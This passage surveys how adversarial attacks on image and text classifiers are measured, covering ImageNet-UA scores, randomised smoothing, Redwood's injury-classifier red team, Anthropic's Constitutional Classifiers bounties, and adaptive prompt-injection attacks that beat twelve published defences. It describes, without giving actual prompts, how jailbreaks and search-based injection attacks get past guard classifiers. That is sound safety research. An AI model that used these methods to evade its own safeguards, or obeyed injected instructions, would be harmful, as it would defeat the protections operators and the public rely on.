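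Real systems also have more parts than the classifier. At Facebook, the models that judge the content of a post are the last of four layers. The first three look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it. The first layer is also meant to stop the rapid trial and error that many black-box attacks need.

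Researchers often measure the effort behind a black-box attack by the number of queries it makes. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners, two specialists, used 320 queries and made their last submission on day 42. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries but finished on day 12. The winners' attack made fewer queries but probably took much more work.

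### The case for small changes

Research on small changes can be useful even if no attacker obeys the limit. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and had hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. The research also tests a necessary condition for security, since a classifier that fails against small changes will also fail against an attacker with more freedom. Carlini and colleagues made this argument as part of their defence of the limits.

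A necessary condition is useful for rejecting defences, but it can be a poor measure of progress. If no classifier fully meets the condition, one that comes closer may still do worse against other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated this with the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images and hopes for a mistake. The defence of Mądry and colleagues more than doubled the failure rate against this attack on CIFAR-10, from 4.8% of clean images with ordinary training to 12.7%.

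Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer's, disagreed in a separate passage of the same paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that designers should weight accuracy on clean and attacked inputs by how often they expect attacks. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 45.8% accuracy under their twenty-step attack. If attackers stay within the limit and an ordinary network gets every attacked input wrong, theirs makes fewer mistakes overall once attacks make up more than about 15% of inputs.

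By 2018, researchers had not found the defence they hoped for, one that would carry over to other kinds of attack. The best defences trained models directly on the kinds of changes used in the test, and these models did not seem to resist other kinds. Gilmer and colleagues therefore suggested keeping whole families of transformations out of training and using them only for testing, to imitate attacks nobody has thought of yet. They added in a footnote that this was unlikely to be a complete solution against an intelligent adversary, partly because random changes do less damage than optimised ones.

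### Six attacks kept out of training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark along these lines, called ImageNet-UA. It assumes that the defender may have trained on L-infinity or L2 changes, and tests with six other attacks:

- L1 limits the sum of the changes to all the numbers in the image.
- Elastic warps the image.
- JPEG alters the frequency components that the JPEG format uses to store a picture.
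- Fog covers the image with fog-like patterns.
- Snow adds snowflakes.
- Gabor adds a streaky kind of noise.

The kinds of attack are new to the defence, but the program optimises each one against the finished network for 200 steps. Optimised snowflakes caused far more errors than random ones, even though they were fainter.

Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each against one of eight attacks (the six above, L-infinity and L2). They then had to decide how strong each test attack should be. A network trained on L2 changes seemed to resist small Elastic changes well but failed against large ones. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), testing too narrow a range of sizes can reverse the conclusions.

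The sizes are also in different units. An L-infinity size of 8 means each pixel value can change by up to eight brightness steps, while a Gabor size of 8 means something else. Kang and colleagues calibrated the sizes using adversarial training accuracy (ATA), the best accuracy against attack $A$ at size $\varepsilon$ that they could get by training on $A$ itself.

The smallest size of each attack leaves such a network's accuracy within three percentage points of the 87% that a network scores without attacks. The largest either reduces its accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. Kang and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size between the two, then picked the six sizes whose ATA values were closest to those of the L-infinity attack. For the Gabor attack, they tried ten sizes from 6.25 to 3,200 and kept 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600.

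The score of a network $M$ against one attack, UAR (unforeseen attack robustness), is then

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the network's accuracy under the attack. A score near 100 means that the network does about as well as one whose designers knew the attack and trained on it.

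For L-infinity, the six ATA values are 84.6, 82.1, 76.2, 66.9, 40.1 and 12.9, which add up to 362.8. An ordinary network has a UAR of 7.3 against this attack, so its six accuracies add up to about 26.5 and average about 4.4%.

Dividing by ATA matters because some attacks are harder to resist than others, even after calibration. The ATA values average 74.9 for Fog and 59.4 for JPEG. A network that averages 45% accuracy against each therefore gets a UAR of 60 for Fog and 76 for JPEG.

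The overall score is the mean over the six held-out attacks:

$$\mathrm{mUAR} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big[\mathrm{UAR}(L_1) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{Elastic}) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{JPEG}) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{Fog}) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{Snow}) + \mathrm{UAR}(\text{Gabor})\big]$$

### When more training against one attack hurts

Kang and colleagues' results for L-infinity training, with two of their L2-trained networks for comparison, were as follows.

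| Training | Clean accuracy | UAR against L-infinity | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, size 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L-infinity, size 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| L-infinity, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, size 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, size 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
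| L2, size 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Up to size 4, training against L-infinity changes also helps against the six attacks not used in training. Going from size 8 to size 32 raises UAR against L-infinity from 82.6 to 88.1 but lowers mUAR from 42.2 to 31.8. A tester who ran only the L-infinity attack would therefore choose the network trained at size 32 over the one trained at size 8. The network trained at size 1 has about the same mUAR as the one trained at size 32 and classifies 15 percentage points more of the clean images correctly.

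Lower accuracy overall could explain some of the drop in mUAR but probably not all of it, because mUAR falls by a quarter between sizes 8 and 32 while clean accuracy falls by only about a ninth. The L2-trained network in the last row is even less accurate on clean images and still has an mUAR of 50.5. Kang and colleagues concluded that training on large L-infinity changes fits the network to that attack and makes it less robust to others.

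This is also the best answer to the claim that resistance to small changes is a step towards general resistance. The claim was true up to a point, but the L-infinity score did not show where that point was.

L2 training did better, improving the scores against every attack except Fog. L1 changes are similar to L2 changes, so the L1 attack, one of the six tests, may have been easier for these networks than a truly unforeseen attack. Even so, the best mUAR of 50.7 is far below the UAR of above 80 that a network can reach against an attack it trained on. Training on L-infinity and L2 changes together took twice the computation and raised the best mUAR only to 50.9.

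Methods that use no attacks in training gave smaller gains but lost little or no clean accuracy. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised a standard network's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0.

In 2023 Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues revised the paper and rebuilt the benchmark. The new version, also titled *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023), has eighteen new attacks, compared with four in the original. They again found a gap between resistance to familiar and unfamiliar attacks, and they found several training methods that narrow it.

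### When an attack counts as unforeseen

A new attack may be no harder to resist than a familiar one. In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) tested a network trained against L2 changes on other kinds of change. Its accuracy under L1 changes of size 0.5 was 91%, the same as on clean images, and they counted this as resistance to an unseen attack. But any change with an L1 size of 0.5 has an L2 size of at most 0.5, so the L1 attack could make only some of the changes available to an L2 attack of size 0.5. That L2 attack cut accuracy to 75%.

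*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines an unforeseen attacker in a way that rules such cases out. The defender trains on a set $S(x)$ of altered versions of an image $x$, and the attacker can produce a set $T(x)$. The attacker is unforeseen if $T(x)$ contains everything in $S(x)$ and more. $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the network's average losses when the attacker picks the worst version from $S(x)$ and $T(x)$ respectively. $L_T$ can never be smaller than $L_S$, which is the necessary-condition argument in symbols, and the defender wants to know how much larger it can be.

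Dai and colleagues split the network into a part $h$ that turns an image into a list of features and a part $g$ that turns the features into an answer. They define the variation of the features as

$$V(h, T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \max_{x_1, x_2 \in T(x)} \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2) \rVert_2$$

This is how far apart the features of two permitted versions of the same image can be, averaged over images. Suppose that $g$ never magnifies a difference in features by more than a factor $\sigma_g$, and that the loss never magnifies a difference in answers by more than $\rho$. Then

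$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma_g\,V(h, T)$$

The proof compares the worst version of an image in $T$ with the worst one in $S$. Both lie in $T$, so on average their features differ by at most $V(h,T)$. The final classifier can multiply that difference by at most $\sigma_g$, and the loss can multiply it by at most another factor of $\rho$. If $\sigma_g$ is 2, $\rho$ is 1 and the variation is 0.2, the unforeseen attacker can add at most 0.4 to the average loss.

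A defender who doesn't know $T$ can't compute $V(h,T)$, so he can only compute $V(h,S)$ and hope that a small value there means a small value for $T$. Dai and colleagues proved that this holds for certain linear feature extractors when both sets have limits of the L-infinity or L2 type. The inference fails if the defender considers no attack, because $S(x)$ then contains only $x$ and the variation is zero for every network, even a fragile one. No proof exists for neural networks. In measurements on 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks, the variation for larger or different pixel limits grew at most in proportion to the variation for the training limit, but this does not show whether the same holds for fog or snow.

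Based on this bound, Dai and colleagues added a penalty on $V(h,S)$ to adversarial training. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, letting the attacker choose the best of several methods, including larger changes, warping and recolouring. The penalty raised accuracy against these attacks from 2.48% to 12.59% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.83% to 72.91%. Random guessing among the ten classes would get about 10%, so the improved network was only slightly better than chance. They also warn that the bound can be quite loose and a poor predictor of the actual loss.

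### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Certified defences come with a proof that no change within a stated limit will alter the classifier's answer. Randomised smoothing is one of the few methods that work on large networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and outputs the most common answer. If the classifier answers "cat" on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, and $p$ is more than half, then no change with an L2 size below

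$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority answer.

This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used for the distance from an image to the nearest error of a linear classifier, with $p = 1 - \mu$. It was exact there only for flat boundaries, but here it gives a distance over which any classifier is guaranteed to keep its majority, because a flat boundary is the worst case. Among all classifiers that answer "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies, the one that loses its majority soonest as the image moves in a given direction has a flat boundary at right angles to that direction.

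With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 0.58. The defender can't check every noisy copy, so he estimates $p$ from a sample. If all 100,000 copies in a sample are classified as "cat", he can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95. The guarantee covers every attack that stays within the radius, including those nobody has invented.

But the radius is small. On ImageNet, Cohen and his colleagues guaranteed correct answers on 49% of images for changes with an L2 size below 0.5. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, shifting every colour value by one brightness step has an L2 size of about 1.5, and a sticker ten pixels square can reach 17. Moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but Gilmer and colleagues note that for most images it is a large change by any of these measures.

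Beyond the radius, the classifier may still be right, but the proof no longer applies. The proof compares noisy copies of the original image with noisy copies of the altered one, and the two groups overlap less as the images move apart. At some distance, the classifier's answers on copies of the original no longer determine its majority answer on copies of the altered image. The theorem about Rabin's encryption scheme had a similar limit, since it remained true while an attacker outside its model read the messages. Researchers have proved guarantees for some other sets of changes, such as rotations, but they must first define the set precisely, and nobody has done that for "any picture that still shows a bird".

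The certificate also guarantees only that the answer will not change, and the answer may be wrong. If the smoothed classifier labels a clean photograph of a dog as a cat, that label may still be certified.

### What happens once the attacks are public

Kang and colleagues asked researchers not to train on their six held-out attacks, because doing so would make the scores meaningless. Two years later, Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, trained one of their comparison networks on the JPEG attack, so JPEG was no longer an unforeseen attack for that network. They disclosed this and had a good reason, since earlier work had found that training on JPEG carried over to other attacks better than training on most attacks did.

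Researchers can also adapt to a public test without training on it. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good variants of a defence, and each variant's score varies by chance, with a standard deviation of two points. The highest-scoring variant will on average score 3.7 points above its true level. If the team publishes that variant, it will have used the same benchmark to choose the defence and to evaluate it. Testers who hold out whole datasets for text classifiers face the same problem.

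These tests also include few kinds of attack, however many images each test uses. Even if Kang and colleagues' six attacks were a random sample of the kinds that future attackers will use, a defence that withstood all six could still fail against up to 39% of those kinds, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. With eighteen attacks, the figure would be 15%. The six are also not a random sample of what real attackers do. None of them removes a company's logo, as phishers did in the pages that Apruzzese and colleagues collected.

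A benchmark's organisers can replace its attacks from time to time, as Kaufmann and colleagues did, or keep some of them secret, as Lincoln Laboratory did with its new intrusions in 1999. Secret attacks stay unfamiliar for longer, but outsiders cannot check whether they are sound, and faulty code has misled many testers. The contest that Brown and colleagues proposed would not need secret attacks, because people would invent attacks after the defender had submitted a program. It would also publish every attack each week, and each new defence would have to withstand all earlier attacks before it could compete.

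## Human red teams against text classifiers, from 2022

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the bird-or-bicycle contest, also proposed a similar project for text, which Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, took up. Redwood's researchers were thinking of future uses of AI in which a single mistake could be catastrophic, so they cared less about a classifier's average accuracy than about whether anybody could make it fail. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how they tried to build a classifier that nobody could make fail.

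### The injury classifier

In the task Ziegler and colleagues used, a language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. The classifier has to reject the fourth sentence if it introduces an injury to a person or animal. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counts, and so do illness and death. People can judge this without special training, so the team hired contractors to label 166,210 pieces of fan fiction and trained the first version of the classifier on those labels.

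The researchers then attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each one. In the first round, contractors wrote passages that they believed described an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. In the second, the researchers used GPT-3 to paraphrase these passages and kept the paraphrases that got past the classifier. Only about a fifth of those still described an injury.

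For the third round, the contractors had a tool that used the gradient to highlight the words with the most influence on the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that lowered the score most. The contractor had to make sure somebody in the story still got hurt. This round added 4,904 examples to the training data.

The finished classifier rejected any sentence that it scored above about 0.2%. At that setting it rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet readers liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones, because the language model could write another sentence to replace each rejected one. A chatbot's filter has less room to be strict, because a user whose harmless question is blocked still needs an answer to that question.

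In a test on 100,033 random passages of ordinary text, the first version missed only two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. The final version also missed two, so the test could not show whether the retraining had helped.

### Minutes per failure

Ziegler and colleagues therefore measured how long contractors needed to find a failure. In the main experiment, each contractor attacked a randomly chosen classifier every day without knowing which one. A smaller experiment compared attacks with and without the tool.

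| Classifier | Minutes per failure, without the tool | Minutes per failure, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 20 | 13 |
| After all three rounds | 44 | 26 |

Versions of the paper by Ziegler and colleagues differ on the gain without the tool. The abstract on the conference website mentions a tripling but gives no times. The published paper and the last preprint both give a rise from 20 to 44 minutes, so the final result is roughly a doubling. The 95% confidence interval for the factor of 2.2 runs from 1.5 to 3.5, so the data do not rule out a tripling.

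How much protection does a doubling buy? If failures turn up at a constant average rate of one every $m$ minutes, the chance of finding at least one within $t$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-t/m}$$

An attacker without the tool would have a 95% chance of breaking the first version within an hour and a 74% chance of breaking the final version. In an eight-hour day, the attacker would almost certainly break both.

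The measurement did show a weakness that random testing had almost missed. The team estimated that about three in 100,000 sentences that passed the first version still contained an injury. They put the labelling cost of finding one by reading random sentences at about $10,000, while a contractor with the tool could find one for about $8.

Replaying old attacks would have made the final version look much better, since it caught most of the examples contractors had written against earlier versions. The examples written against the final version fooled the earlier versions nearly as often. This suggests that retraining fixed some errors without creating many new ones, but left plenty of the original errors in place.

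### What the contractors were looking for

The number of minutes also depends on what counts as a failure. The contractors were told to get the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, so they drifted towards borderline cases. In a sample of ten examples against the final version, the worst one only implied that a character's father had died earlier. The people who checked these examples also had no "unsure" option, because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, so they labelled many doubtful cases as injuries.

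A Redwood researcher who used the same tool for about an hour found a much worse failure. The classifier accepted a passage in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly, after which the sentence digresses into a list of military suggestions.

The team later published a reassessment. They had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they said they had fallen well short. They regretted the overly positive tone of their first announcement. After the paper came out, one of them found another blatant failure in about 40 minutes. They also discovered that the classifier had hardly learned from the tool-assisted examples. It gave more than 99% of those held back for validation a score below 50%, although most of them contained an injury. It had seemed to recognise them only because the cut-off was very strict.

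They suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize the tool's output, as the image network had learned to read the label from the noise. But they didn't conclude that adversarial training cannot work for text, because any of three choices could explain the disappointing result: they had used a small model, retrained it only once during the last round, and not rewarded contractors for finding blatant failures.

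### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, ran a much larger test of guard classifiers, separate models that screen a language model's inputs or outputs and block what they classify as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what is forbidden. The rules allow explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, but forbid helping someone acquire restricted ones. Language models wrote training examples for each rule. One classifier checks the user's message, while another checks the reply as it is generated and can stop it before it is finished.

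The classifiers were meant to prevent universal jailbreaks in questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting method that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and yields highly detailed, specific answers. A beginner who wanted to make a weapon would need correct help with many steps and could not check it, so an occasional lucky answer would be of little use. In their simple model, an attacker who has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step has a chance of $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, of getting ten in a row. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and it underestimates the attacker's chances if he can keep rephrasing a question until it works.

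Anthropic invited 405 people, most of whom had some jailbreaking experience, through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. About 183 actively took part. Anthropic gave them two months and a list of ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that the testers worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated this estimate on the hours that some testers reported, and those reports may be too high.

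A language model graded each answer against a list of key points drawn from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as that model did on average. None of the 113 reports had passing answers to all ten questions. No tester matched the unguarded model's full level of detail on more than six questions, even with all of that person's reports combined.

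Some of the successes were less serious than they looked. Testers often won points by asking vaguer, harmless-sounding questions or by getting very long replies, which happened to match items on the list but gave little practical help. Sharma and colleagues concluded that attackers go for the weakest part of a system, which here was the grading. The 4,720 hours therefore include time spent on beating the grader.

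One report contained an apparent universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) through after the classifier had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues left it out because the classifier itself had worked. This is reasonable in a study of classifiers, though the answers would have been just as useful to an attacker.

The prototype's bigger problem was refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's own website. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked more than 95% of a set of computer-generated attacks. But Sharma and colleagues tested that version only with automated attacks, so they had no system with both a low refusal rate and thousands of hours of human testing.

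### The public trial

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a guarded model in a challenge with eight levels. The Decoder (2025) reported that someone passed all eight within six days. By then participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours, but nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every level. By the end of the trial, four of the 339 active participants had passed all eight levels, and Anthropic accepted that one of them had a universal jailbreak.

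The public found a universal jailbreak in fewer hours than the first red team had spent without finding one. The public may have faced a more lenient filter than the prototype, but the larger number of people could explain the difference even if the two systems were equally hard to break. If one person in 339 has the skill or luck to find a universal jailbreak, a red team of 183 people drawn from the same population would have a 58% chance of including no such person.

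### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounty tests of four later systems, all on weapons questions. The paper counts a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack gets answers to at least six of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
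|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, with separate classifiers for questions and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the question and the reply together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 2025 design had a gap because the classifier that checked the replies was not given the questions. Four of the 13 attacks on it got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found those four reported an average of 27 hours' work. The prototype with the same basic design had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but it refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, compared with less than one conversation in a thousand for the 2025 version.

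The final version starts with a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the language model computes anyway as it writes. The probe takes almost no compute to run and passes about 5.5% of traffic on to a full classifier. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version. One tester found the only high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no attack got answers to all eight questions.

Whether a jailbreak that works on six of eight questions counts as universal depends on the definition. It meets the one used by Cunningham and colleagues, which requires a majority of the questions, but Sharma and colleagues had required the vast majority.

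The final version has the lowest failure rate in the table, but that rate is based on very little data. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the final version would have done this well about 15% of the time. The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort, as it was in the phishing competition.

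The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, gave testers sample questions with the grading lists, and replaced half of the target questions. The higher reward and extra information should have made failures easier to find, which counts in favour of those systems. The effect of the new questions is harder to guess, because testers in the first test had found it far harder to get answers to some questions than to others.

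### Putting a price on an attack

It is useful to know how much effort it takes to get past a text classifier, even though nobody can prove that the classifier will stop every harmful request. Makers of safes have long worked this way. A safe with the American rating TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of work by testers with power tools, and a buyer can compare that with the time a guard needs to arrive. An AI company can similarly compare the effort a jailbreak takes with the effort its likely attackers could make. Measuring this effort also accounts for attackers who adapt to the defence, which testing against a fixed list of attacks cannot do.

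Disguising requests and replies to get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of them right, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore end up with a much less capable assistant, though the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that harms the answers less.

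If nobody succeeds, the rule of three gives a lower limit on the average time needed to find a failure. After 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak, a tester could be 95% confident that finding one takes more than about 1,600 hours on average. But this assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a success, and an expert is more likely to succeed in an hour than a beginner. For the final version in the table, the whole group worked for 1,736 hours to find one serious failure, but the person who found it needed only 30. The group's total is closer to the number of hours a company has to pay for when it doesn't know in advance who will succeed, while the 30 hours are more relevant for a skilled attacker.

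Redwood's contractors found mostly borderline failures, while its own researchers found blatant ones. Testers in Anthropic's bounty programme had found no universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools. Having many testers helps only if they differ in skill and approach.

Pay affects who takes part and how long they persist. The first bounty programme paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for surveys, or about $20 per estimated hour. Many experts could earn much more elsewhere. An unclaimed reward of $15,000 doesn't mean that an attack would cost more than $15,000. A tester who expects to need 50 hours for a 5% chance at the top reward can expect $750 from it, or $15 an hour, and may sensibly decide not to start. Someone who succeeds might prefer to keep the method secret or sell it. The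 programme also paid in full for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's, so testers had little reason to look for attacks that produced more detail.

The testers' access matters as much as their skill. Redwood's contractors saw the classifier's exact score after every edit and, with the tool, information from its gradient. Anthropic's testers could only send messages to the finished system and read its replies. They knew its general design, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, but not the classifiers' parameters. They also learned which of their answers had passed, which Sharma and colleagues consider more help than a real attacker would get. Their hours are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who has stolen a copy, and aren't directly comparable with Redwood's minutes, because the two measure different things.

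A universal jailbreak also differs from a burglary in that only the first attacker has to do all the work. Whoever finds it can post the text or method online, and everyone else can then use it with almost no effort until the company notices and retrains its classifier.

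## Language-model defences: fixed attack lists against adaptive attackers, from 2023

Researchers collect jailbreaks that people have posted online into datasets. By 2025, the usual way to test a new language-model defence was to run one of these datasets against it and count how many attacks still worked. Researchers mostly tested defences against prompt injection the same way. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study of twelve such defences, calls this "strictly worse" than the state of image research a decade earlier. That is a little harsh, since almost nobody tested image defences adaptively in 2017 either, but language-model researchers did have those earlier mistakes to learn from.

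### Why testers used stored prompts

Adaptive attacks on images take little computation because an attacker can change an image in small steps. If raising a pixel from 120 to 121 brings the classifier a little closer to a mistake, raising it to 122 will probably bring it closer still. Text can't be changed in small steps, because it is made of separate tokens. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, so an attacker can compute a gradient, but following it leads to numbers that match no token. The attacker has to pick a nearby real token instead, and swapping one word for another can change the model's answer unpredictably.

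The best-known attack of this kind, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps to find a string of 20 tokens. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at 256,000 runs of the model for a single harmful request. Experienced people regularly did better by trial and error, but their time is expensive too. So researchers typically replayed old prompts, or ran something like GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defence.

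Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small sets of stored prompts speed up research, let groups with little computing power take part, and can reveal a large effect. But the common datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and some researchers use as few as 40. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 42% to 58%. This interval applies only to prompts like those in the dataset, and real attackers will write different ones.

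### The agent-hijacking test

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a comparison of old and new attacks. The institute used AgentDojo, a test environment from ETH Zurich in which an AI agent does tasks such as handling email or booking travel. Some of the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions, and a program checks whether the agent carried them out. AgentDojo comes with a few ready-made attacks.

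CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest ready-made attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks, practising on some of the office tasks and testing on the rest. Their strongest attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked without adjustment in three other AgentDojo environments.

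The institute also tested how much repeating an attack helps. Across five malicious tasks, a single try succeeded 57% of the time on average, and at least one of 25 tries succeeded 80% of the time. If every attack had a 57% chance on each try, almost none would fail 25 times in a row. About a fifth did, so the chance of success must have varied a lot between attacks. Where all 25 tries fail, an attacker needs a new approach.

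### Twelve defences and one search loop

The team behind *The Attacker Moves Second*, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, chose defences of four types:

- Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks which parts to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside data, and RPO adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful answers.
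- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters (guard classifiers).
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent still takes the same action, the instruction probably came from the data.

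All the attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, and uses the most promising to update the next round of proposals. Projected gradient descent on an image works in roughly the same way, using the gradient to make proposals. In the team's search attack, one language model rewrote earlier attempts and another rated the results from 1 to 10. If the score had recorded only success or failure, the search would have had no guidance until its first success, much like gradient descent when the gradient is zero.

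In another version, the team trained the attacking model itself by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They also gave this model the methods section of each defence's paper. The team used GCG against one defence. Human attackers followed the same loop by hand.

The table gives results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The attack figures come from 80 AgentDojo cases, and the search used up to 800 queries per case. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

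| Defence | Type | Ready-made attack | Search attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
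| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Secret check | 0% | 89% | 58% |

(The 2% for MetaSecAlign is its designers' figure. The team measured 5%.)

The other four defences did no better on their own benchmarks. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. The original papers for most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

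A ready-made attack can also make a defence look effective when the model itself resisted the attack. On GPT-5 Mini the ready-made attack never worked, even without a defence, so any defence tested that way would have got a perfect score. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases.

GPT-5 Mini is also the model on which the defences did best, with Spotlighting reducing the search attack's success to 47% and PIGuard to 49%. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. The team believes a larger search would succeed on this model too, which is plausible, but did not run one.

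### A crowd against a program

The team also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. In each of 29 scenarios, participants targeted the same defence on the same model as the search attack. The search attack succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, and in each scenario, at least one participant succeeded.

But this compares one run of a program with a crowd. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two. The program's results varied a lot between runs, so several runs per scenario would probably have narrowed the gap. The result is a good argument for inviting many attackers, but weaker evidence that people are better at attacking than programs.

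A defence that fails can still make an attacker work harder. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of human attackers' submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% with MELON, so a success took about 250 submissions on average instead of nine. With PromptGuard, the share of successful submissions was higher than without it on five of six models. This probably reflects who took part and how hard they tried, since a filter is unlikely to help attackers that much. The same factors may have affected the MELON figures.

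### Comparisons from 2026

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li accepted at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, repeated the comparison on newer models. Language models attacked AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker's first message succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. After 15 rounds, in which the attacker could read each reply and change its approach, attacks succeeded 8.3% to 19.0% of the time.

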